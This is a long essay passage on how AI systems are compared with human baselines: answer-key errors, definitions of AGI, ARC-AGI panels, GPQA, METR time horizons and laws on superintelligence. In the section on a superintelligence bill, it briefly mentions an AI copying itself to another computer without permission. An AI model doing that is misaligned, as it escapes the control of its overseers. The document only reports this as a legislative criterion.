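All of this assumes that the answer key is right. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) checked the keys of ten benchmarks. The benchmarks covered topics such as social situations, irony, moral judgement and theory of mind, and none required specialist knowledge. They drew 30 items from each benchmark and had 240 people rate the possible answers on sliders from 1 to 100.

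On average, only 63.5% of participants agreed with the official answer. On 80 of the 300 items, fewer than half did. One item asked whether the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was supportive. Most participants thought it was, but the official answer was "unsupportive".

About 24 people rated each item, so an item with 45% agreement might well have majority support in a larger sample. A majority can also be wrong about a factual question, such as whether the same film character spoke two lines, but no such fact settles whether a remark is supportive. A model that has learned the habits of whoever wrote the key could score 100% on such items and look superhuman, when it has only learned to disagree with most people.

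The slider ratings also showed how much information a single correct answer leaves out. Of the ratings, 57.7% fell between 20 and 80, even though nearly all the official answers corresponded to one end of the scale. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing a model's spread of answers with the spread among people. This makes sense for a system meant to predict or imitate people, but less sense for an AI that checks drug doses, which shouldn't reproduce people's error rate.

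### Should testers stop using human tests?

Sühr and colleagues think a personality test made for people doesn't measure the same thing in an AI. They compare giving a model such a test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died. They want researchers to find out which traits vary between AI systems and build tests for those. These researchers would have some advantages over psychologists because they can change a model's training or rerun it with the answer options in a different order.

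François Chollet, who created the ARC series of abstract puzzles, had made a related argument years earlier in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He pointed out that developers can study the tasks in a human intelligence test and write their own solutions into a program, which then passes without any general ability. He proposed using methods from psychology to build new tests of how well a system acquires skills, and he still wanted these tests to allow a fair comparison with people.

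A test designed for AI can still be invalid. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) introduced a questionnaire for language models and found that the models' descriptions of themselves did not match their behaviour. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled what population such a test should represent. A leaderboard of 4,500 models may contain mostly variants of a few originals, and it is unclear whether one model should count as an individual or a population.

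*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that strict invariance is hard to achieve even between human groups, especially across cultures, and dismisses the usual statistical checks as irrelevant to models. The first point is true and a good reason not to demand perfect invariance. But the gaps between people and models in several of these studies are very large, and psychologists who find a large gap between two cultures revise the items or stop comparing the scores.

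The case against using human tests on AI is strongest when someone uses a score to claim that a model has a trait, such as intelligence, and will therefore do well on other tasks. It is much weaker when the test is the work itself. For example, a hospital can compare how many fractures its radiologists and an AI system find in the hospital's X-rays, without assuming that both see the images the same way.

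Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy and abstraction, would keep such tests but add the controls that psychologists use with babies and animals. Her advice in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 NeurIPS conference talk, includes looking for other explanations when a system succeeds, varying the test items and studying how the system reached its answers. Oskar Pfungst exposed Clever Hans with such controls, showing that the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when it couldn't see the questioner's face.

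Mitchell's own group applied the method to simple ARC-style puzzles, which require the solver to infer the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. They asked for the rule as well as the new grid. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for o3 and two other reasoning models. The rest of the models' correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples by accident, which accuracy alone would not reveal. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, call for the same approach in reply to Kosinski, accumulating evidence from many experiments that each rule out another explanation.

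Controls can also go wrong if testers treat every difference from people as a defect. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two forms of this anthropocentric bias in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024). One is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability, when the cause may be incidental, such as the question format or a limit on answer length. The other is to dismiss a success because the model used a method that people don't.

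In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, and found that it used sines and cosines. No child adds that way, but the method works on sums the network has never seen, so it would be odd to deny that the network can add. A language model might similarly keep track of beliefs by listing who saw what. If it passed the transparent-bag story and every other control, its unfamiliar method would be a poor reason to say that it didn't understand false beliefs. We would still need separate evidence before expecting it to comfort a friend or keep a secret as well as a six-year-old.

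## Which adults should stand for people in general?

Claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the full range of human mental work, nearly always compare AI with adults. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, helped popularise the term and described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), including Legg himself, object in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that this description leaves open "which people?" Their paper and two later ones each give a different answer, and a system could count as AGI under one and fall well short under another.

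### Adults who have the skill

Morris and colleagues rate AI systems by level. A Level 1 system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. Level 2, "Competent", starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and Level 3, "Expert", at the 90th. Level 4 starts at the 99th, according to the summary in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), and a Level 5 system outperforms everyone. The percentiles count only adults who have the relevant skill, so for writing in English they count only adults who are literate and fluent in English.

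This rule makes sense for a single task. Most adults can't program at all, so a system with almost no programming ability could beat the average adult. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 adults can program, and a system does better than 50 of those 100. It is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, which makes it Competent. But it beats 950 of all 1,000 adults, and being at the 95th percentile makes it sound like an expert.

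Under this rule, a "Competent AGI" has to reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and the skilled adults are different people for each task. Some can translate Hungarian, some can read X-rays, and some can prepare a company's tax return. Hardly anyone can do all three, and nobody can do most of the tasks on a long list of this kind. A system that earned the label "Competent" on that list would be more versatile than any person. If the list contained only everyday tasks such as reading, arithmetic and planning a trip, many adults would qualify. Morris and colleagues leave the choice of tasks to a future benchmark, so we can't yet tell whether the label describes a system more versatile than any person or one that matches many adults.

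"Levels of AGI" rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Competent (Level 2) at short essays and simple coding, but as Emerging (Level 1) at most tasks, including mathematics.

### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of "a well-educated adult". It includes only abilities that such adults often have, and explicitly excludes their combined expertise, which no one person could have.

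Their list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. The list has ten broad abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each is worth up to 10 percentage points, and 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, as released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4 out of 10 for vision, and 0 for storing long-term memories.

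The 57% is the share of a checklist that the system completed, using weights that Hendrycks and colleagues chose. It is not a percentile, and it does not mean that the system is slightly more than half of a person. They concede that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would be badly impaired, so they recommend reporting all ten scores.

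*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, praises this one for specifying its reference population precisely. But the method doesn't require testing a sample of well-educated adults. Anyone can judge whether an AI has completed the tasks, much as the judges in Angoff's method imagine a candidate who is only just competent. Burnell and colleagues, who wrote the third proposal, complain that earlier AGI benchmarks, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

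The definition is more demanding than its wording suggests, and few real adults would probably score 100%. The sample questions include one on the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and another on the role of the Guardian Council in Iran. Many people with degrees could answer at most one of these. A deaf professor would lose most of the 10 points for hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this, since they write that 100% represents a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered all the areas, not just someone with a college degree.

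A comparison can show that a system falls short even if it's unclear which adults should stand for people in general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* concludes that the 2025 systems fail, because the definition it uses requires them to match people across the full profile of abilities. A system that can't store any new long-term memories would fail against almost any adult, educated or not.

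### Ten percentiles instead of one score

Burnell and colleagues also divide thinking into ten parts, but would measure people as well as machines. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

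The protocol Google DeepMind published in March 2026 starts with a large set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate particular abilities and vary in format, and some should be easy for people but hard for machines. The testers keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent body audits the tasks and the results.

The testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, including access to any tools the AI system uses. If the system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer tests the system's memory, so people who take it without a search engine are not a fair comparison.

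Next, the testers calculate one score per faculty for every person and for the system. They could average the task scores or fit an item response model. They then convert each of the system's scores into a percentile and report how uncertain each estimate is, since an AI system may give different answers when they repeat a task.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles. Burnell and colleagues interpret a score below the median on any faculty as a significant weakness that would probably cause trouble in at least some real situations. They expect a system that scores above the median on all ten to do well in many situations.

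This second standard is also harder to meet than it looks. If the ten faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all of them (0.5^10). But human abilities tend to be correlated. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, about one person in eleven would score above the median on all ten. A system that only just passed on every faculty would therefore be a better all-rounder than most people in the sample, even though each of its scores would be average.

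Burnell and colleagues propose sampling adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, in proportions that match the population's demographics. They exclude children because they want to know how a system will perform in real-world situations, which call for knowledge and abilities that usually develop fully only in adulthood and that formal education usually strengthens.

DeepMind's education requirement would also exclude the 9% of US adults aged 25 and over who had no high school diploma in 2022, according to census figures cited in *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024). By the same figures, requiring a bachelor's degree would exclude 63%. DeepMind's rule would exclude a far larger share of adults in countries where fewer people finish school. Burnell and colleagues do not name a country, so "demographically representative" could describe quite different samples.

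They acknowledge that any practical sample will probably miss the extremes of human ability. A sample of 1,000 adults should include about ten people from the top 1% on a given faculty, but it has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including someone whose ability is one in a million. They therefore call for further scrutiny of any system that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. Such a system might still be far behind the best human mathematicians or novelists.

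### The typical person or Einstein

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reserves the term AGI for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those of exceptional people. One test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Albert Einstein had done by 1915. No percentile could express this standard, because no sample of the public would include someone with Einstein's ability. The test is criterion-referenced, since it requires a specific achievement, but Hassabis chose that achievement because one exceptional person managed it.

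Legg uses "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. The standard is a person of ordinary ability, so the system would not have to discover a new theory of gravity. But it would have to avoid strange mistakes that people seldom make, so a system that proves theorems but loses track of a conversation from last week might not qualify.

Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts could both be right, though they look inconsistent if we treat AGI as a single thing. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reported in November 2026 that Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by then above 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. In October, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. One system might match the typical person in 2027, and another might match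 the full human range in 2029.

Averaging the two dates would not give a forecast of either event. The forecasts also differ in form, because Legg gave a probability for a deadline while Hassabis gave a range of years in which he expects AGI to arrive. Both imply fast progress. Legg's date is probably more useful to an employer planning for systems that can do ordinary office work, and Hassabis's is probably more useful to a research institute that wants to know when AI will match its best theorists.

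### How ARC-AGI turns the public into a baseline

The ARC-AGI tests are among the few AGI benchmarks backed by a large human study. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, runs the tests and defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

The human score for the first version, from 2019, came mainly from two people who scored 97% and 98% on its private puzzles. A separate study gave the public puzzles to 1,729 online workers, who averaged 64% on the evaluation set. The public puzzles were, if anything, easier than the private ones, so the difference probably reflects who took the test and how hard they tried.

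Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people in person for the second version of the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-2*. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $150, plus $5 for each correct task. A task could enter the benchmark only if at least two people solved at least part of it within two attempts. The leaderboard then listed a human panel at 100%.

That 100% means that each task could be solved by someone, not that one person could solve them all. Overall, participants solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a critique, estimates a human average of at most 53% on the semi-private tasks that ARC Prize uses to score AI systems. The estimate is based on a chart in which about 4.8 people solved each task, out of the nine or ten who usually tried. By that estimate, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already overtaken the average participant,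 although the leaderboard made AI appear to be at barely half the human level.

*ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of analogies between distant subjects, reports two human scores for the same 80 undergraduates. In one set of results, 69% of individual answers were correct, and at least two people solved 96% of the tasks. In the other, the figures were 58% and 93.5%. Using the "at least two people" measure instead of the average person's score therefore raises the human score by 27 points in the first set and 35.5 in the second.

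*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a benchmark of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. The foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 per 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level.

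This rule is good at removing impossible games, but it lets through some that most people can't solve. If only one adult in ten could solve a certain game, the chance that at least two players out of ten would do so is about 26%:

P(at least 2 of 10) = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.26

In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten players solved one of the 25 public games, while only two of fourteen solved another. Across the 25 games, players succeeded in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%, and ARC Prize designed the private games to be harder. Pay may explain some of the failures, since a player stuck on a hard game could earn more by moving on to an easier one.

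The scoring uses a second human baseline, the number of actions people need to finish a level. ARC Prize first used the second-best player on each level, but one lucky run could make that baseline very hard to match. It switched to the median among players who completed the level, and takes the slower of the two middle players when their number is even. If h is this baseline and a is the AI's number of actions, then, apart from a cap on the reward for beating people:

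level score = (h / a)²

Suppose ten people try a level and four finish it, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The baseline is 40. An AI that takes 80 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 400 scores 1%. The "median" player came third out of ten, because ARC Prize takes the median only among people who finished. This resembles the rule about skilled adults in Morris and colleagues' levels.

Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights from 1 to 5, so a player who matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A typical member of the public would score well below 100% on this scale, since most attempts at the public games ended without a solution.

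### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize compared this with its finding that humans can solve 100% of the games. But the models' score is an average measure of efficiency, while the human figure is the share of games that at least two people solved. The gap in ability was still real, since a person who solved four games in ten would have scored far above 1%.

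| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) and ARC Prize's list of results both report GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the standard setup.

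ARC Prize reports results from both setups because they serve different purposes. The standard setup gives every company's model the same interface, which makes it useful for ranking models. OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* points out that commercial developers fit the setup to each model's features. The adapted setup seems closer to what the people in San Francisco experienced, because they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

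ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the September model with people directly. With the adapted setup, the model used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize concluded that the model had surpassed human parity on this measure but did not call it AGI, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

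The human panel is another reason for caution, because ARC Prize's definition of AGI refers to "any skill a human can" acquire, which is close to Hassabis's standard, while its baseline is much closer to Legg's. A system that learns new games faster than the median successful visitor to a testing centre has met a demanding version of the typical-person standard for that kind of learning, but the comparison can't show whether it would also outperform the fastest human learners.

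### Who comes to the test

ARC Prize did not select participants for skill, and they came from many occupations, but all of them were able and willing to attend a 90-minute session at a centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize calls its study "controlled" in one place and the people who tried each game a "small uncontrolled panel" in another. Both descriptions are fair, because ARC Prize controlled the testing conditions but did not match the panel to any population.

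Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship in the ARC-AGI-2 sample between performance and any recorded personal characteristic, including occupation, programming skill and mathematical background. This is some evidence that the mix of volunteers matters less for abstract puzzles than it would for a chemistry quiz. But the study could compare only the kinds of people who took part, so if none were farmers who left school at twelve, for example, it can't show how such farmers would have done.

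Psychologists have the same problem on a larger scale. In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan called the usual participants WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They cited an analysis of leading psychology journals in which 96% of participants came from countries with about 12% of the world's population. Many were students taking psychology courses.

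Such samples can mislead researchers even about basic perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Henrich and colleagues describe a study in which American students saw one line as equal to the other only when it was about a fifth longer. San foragers from the Kalahari hardly experienced the illusion. An AI system that judged the lines correctly would seem to see differently from people if testers compared it only with the American students, but much as people do if they compared it only with the San.

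*ARCANA* gives a similar warning about its undergraduates. Someone who doesn't know a physical law can't draw an analogy with it, so a low score may reflect missing knowledge rather than weak reasoning. The same person might outperform the students on analogies from farming or fishing.

Paid online samples are cheap and can be much more varied than a psychology class, but they have their own biases. Participants need a computer and an internet connection, and usually have to read the language of the test. Some take paid studies every week and are unusually practised at tests, while others rush because they earn more by finishing quickly. Practised participants would make a human baseline too high and rushed ones would make it too low, so we can't correct for the bias just by adding or subtracting a few points.

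Testers can make a sample more representative by setting quotas, as publishers of intelligence tests do, or by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. If 5% of participants lack a secondary education and 10% of the population does, each of their answers can count about double. Weighting fails if the sample contains nobody from a group, and it can't correct for characteristics that nobody recorded, such as how much a person enjoys puzzles. Romero and colleagues would aim for norms that cover the whole world's population, which would require estimates for many people who have never been tested on any AI benchmark.

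### Whom do laws mean by "human"?

A loose comparison has more serious consequences in a law, because companies may have to decide whether the law covers their systems. The US Congress's definition of AI in the defence authorisation act for 2019 includes systems that solve tasks requiring "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action". Congress did not need to say which humans it meant, because the definition describes a kind of task without setting a level of performance, and even a six-year-old perceives, plans and communicates.

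The European Union's 2024 AI Act identifies the most powerful models by comparing them with other AI models, not with people. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises whenever a better model appears. Because this is hard to apply, the Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, a number the developer can calculate without testing anybody.

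California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest models, also uses a computing threshold to decide which models it covers. It refers to human ability in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model giving "expert-level assistance" with making biological or chemical weapons. The law doesn't define "expert", which could mean a new PhD or one of the few people who have worked in a weapons programme.

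The choice of adults matters far more for bills about superintelligence. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, defines artificial superintelligence partly as the ability to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. If "human" means the typical adult, this standard is close to Legg's minimal AGI, and some current systems may nearly meet it. If "human" means the best people in each domain, the standard is close to what most researchers mean by superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, use the word for an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains.

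The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and create a new federal department for AI. It has not become law. Under a ban, whether a product is legal could depend on which people it is compared with. A developer would want the court to compare its system with the world's leading experts, while a prosecutor would probably accept a comparison with the average adult. Legislators could settle this in advance by naming a group and a percentile, as Burnell and colleagues do, but a regulator would then have to recruit and test those people before it could enforce the ban.

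The bill also covers systems that have certain "precursor" traits. A list of traits can avoid the question of which people to compare AI with if each trait describes what a system does rather than how it measures up to people. Copying itself to another computer without permission is one such trait. The list has to be drawn up carefully, because systems far short of superintelligence can also have a listed trait. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, a November 2026 article in the magazine Reason, makes that complaint in its title.

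## How are experts and working professionals used as the baseline?

Testers who want to know whether an AI system can do a particular job compare it with people who do that job for a living. The result depends on whom they recruit and how those people work.

In an invented example, ten accountants prepare the same set of tax returns. The seven who work in tax average 90% and the three auditors average 60%, for an overall average of 81%. An AI system that scores 85% is above the average for the whole group but below the average for the tax accountants, so the testers have to define the occupation before they can interpret the score. They also have to screen applicants by degree, years of experience or a trial task, and stricter screening usually raises the human score. Pay matters because contractors who earn the same for a careless answer as for a careful one have little reason to spend more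 time on it. Making accountants work without tax software, or in half the usual time, makes the task harder than their real job.

### What "PhD-level" meant on GPQA

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a clever outsider could not answer them by searching the web. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were working towards one, got 65% right, or 74% after discounting errors that the specialists identified in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even though they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour on average. Random guessing would get 25%.

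The outsiders' poor results are good evidence that the questions require specialist knowledge. But the 65% "PhD-level" baseline combines the results of specialists who each answered questions in their own field, and a physicist is an outsider on the biology questions. If the three subjects had the same number of questions, and a specialist did as well outside their field as GPQA's outsiders did, one person with a PhD would score (65 + 34 + 34) / 3, or about 44%, on the whole test.

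Most reports of AI results use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. This selection probably removes many faulty questions, but the checkers' answers can't provide a fair baseline, since questions were included partly because the checkers got them right. A fair baseline requires new specialists, and the usual figure of about 70% comes from a group that OpenAI recruited in 2024.

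GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 92.6%, far above the specialists. On a difficult written question with a settled answer, a model like this is more likely to choose correctly than someone with a doctorate in the subject. Part of its lead probably comes from making fewer careless mistakes than the specialists, which is a real advantage but not the same as knowing more chemistry.

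A model's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show that it can do what people do to earn a PhD. Universities award doctorates for original research, and a doctoral student may spend months choosing a question or finding out why an instrument gives odd readings. The test includes none of this work. Models may be able to do some of it, but we would need to give them research tasks to find out.

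### How METR measures AI in human working time

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled professionals. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes successfully 50% of the time. The time horizon doesn't directly show whether the AI is better or worse than the professionals.

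METR's original study used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took a person a few seconds. One of the longest, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, took about eight hours. For the longer tasks, METR hired contractors with relevant experience, about five years on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The contractors worked in the same computing environment as the AI systems, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than others. METR's own staff timed the shortest tasks. In all, people made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

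The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas an ordinary average would be two and a half. The geometric mean gives less weight to the occasional very slow attempt, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicted AI success better.

AI systems then try each task several times, and a logistic curve describes how their success rate falls as tasks get longer:

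P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the AI's time horizon and β sets how steeply success declines. Researchers choose the h and β that best fit the AI's successes and failures. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose that h is two hours and β is 0.86. The AI should complete about 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The 80% horizon is more relevant to someone who needs reliable work, though an 80% success rate would still be poor for an employee.

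The 50% success rate is an average over quite different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks were in each group could use the model much more effectively than the average suggests.

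The formula is close to Rasch's model, with the logarithm of human time in place of an item's difficulty. This makes the scale easy to understand, but it assumes that tasks get harder for AI in step with the logarithm of the time they take people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption on 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems. It held fairly well over most of the range, but difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A doubling of the time horizon, like a year of mental age, therefore isn't always the same amount of progress. An AI could go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

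### What happens when the professionals fail

Only 286 of the contractors' 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR leaves the failures out when it calculates task lengths. This can make a hard task look short. Suppose that four engineers try a task. Two finish, in two hours and eight hours, and the other two give up. The task's length is then recorded as four hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. If the two who gave up would each have needed 16 hours, the geometric mean for all four would be eight hours. The recorded length is half of what it should be, which understates the ability of an AI that can do the task.

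Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias but have a reason for leaving out the failures. Some contractors lacked the right expertise or seemed to lose interest, and the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early on a hard task and moving to one where they could earn more. If an engineer quits after 20 minutes for that reason, we learn little about how long the task would take.

The same problem affects the time horizon calculated for the contractors themselves. It comes out at about 90 minutes, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in 2025, which would mean it had overtaken skilled professionals if the human figure were accurate. Kwa and colleagues think that figure is artificially low, and the incentive to quit makes this plausible.

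The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with the failed attempts included. The AI systems' horizons rose by 28 to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10%. This is expected, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount doesn't change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one error that would change it. If stronger engineers tended to get the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and newer models would seem to have improved less than they had.

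Long tasks are also difficult to time. A 30-hour task takes most of a working week, and a tester needs several people to complete it. METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that engineers typically made about four attempts at each task, and that METR used an expert's estimate instead of measured times for 29% of tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that long tasks more often have estimated times. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours on this set, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on these tasks were unreliable.

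### Outside contractors and a project's own maintainers

Professionals can differ in their familiarity with a project as well as in skill. METR compared how quickly outside contractors and the project's maintainers resolved five issues from one of METR's own software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's mark out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
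| Fix a missing folder in a data pipeline | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1.0 |
| Change a statistical resampling method | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| Add comments across ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors were good engineers who didn't know the project. Some had to look up tools it used or review a statistical method. A maintainer would already know these things, along with where the relevant code was and what had gone wrong before.

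The AI systems of the time succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. The models failed to add the comments in all 30 attempts, although this was one of the quickest issues for a maintainer. Kwa and colleagues noticed that models and contractors struggled for different reasons. The models had knowledge of the tools but had trouble with the project's larger context.

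A two-hour time horizon therefore refers to work that would take a capable newcomer two hours. If the ratios from this small experiment held more widely, a maintainer might do the same work in 7 to 24 minutes. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelance contractor, and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work. Only four of the contractors' times are available, too few to give a reliable conversion rate, but the gap is large enough that even a rough figure matters.

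It also matters to a company deciding whom an AI might replace. METR's baseline is close to the work of freelancers who take on short, clearly described jobs for strangers, but it is much less relevant to a programmer who has maintained the same billing system for ten years, at least until the AI has a good way to learn what she knows about it.

### Where the time horizon stood in November 2026

In their November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added harder tasks and found that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. That is more than three working days of a skilled person's time. Models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks, where the aim is to maximize something such as a program's speed.

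These two results complement each other. A time horizon alone doesn't show how the AI compares with people, because the people may fail at many long tasks too. Comparing results directly on the same task does show this, without converting them into hours.

Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year, compared with doubling about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Counting the failed human attempts would raise horizons by at most 47%, which is about two months of progress at the current rate. The gap between contractors and maintainers is a factor of 5 to 18, which corresponds to between 8 and 15 months at that rate if models improve as fast on work that needs context as they do on METR's tasks. An error in the baseline may therefore change the date at which AI is expected to match a given kind of worker, but not the expectation that it will.

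The condition matters because models may be improving faster at tasks with checkable answers, which are easier to train on. METR also tested work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but they compare less favourably with professionals there than in coding.

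### Professionals as judges in GDPval

A computer program can check whether code runs, but judging a legal memo or a plan for a patient's care takes someone who knows the field. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses professionals both to set the human standard and to judge the results. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work and completed them, producing documents, spreadsheets or designs. Others in the same occupation then compared this work with an AI system's version, without knowing which was which.

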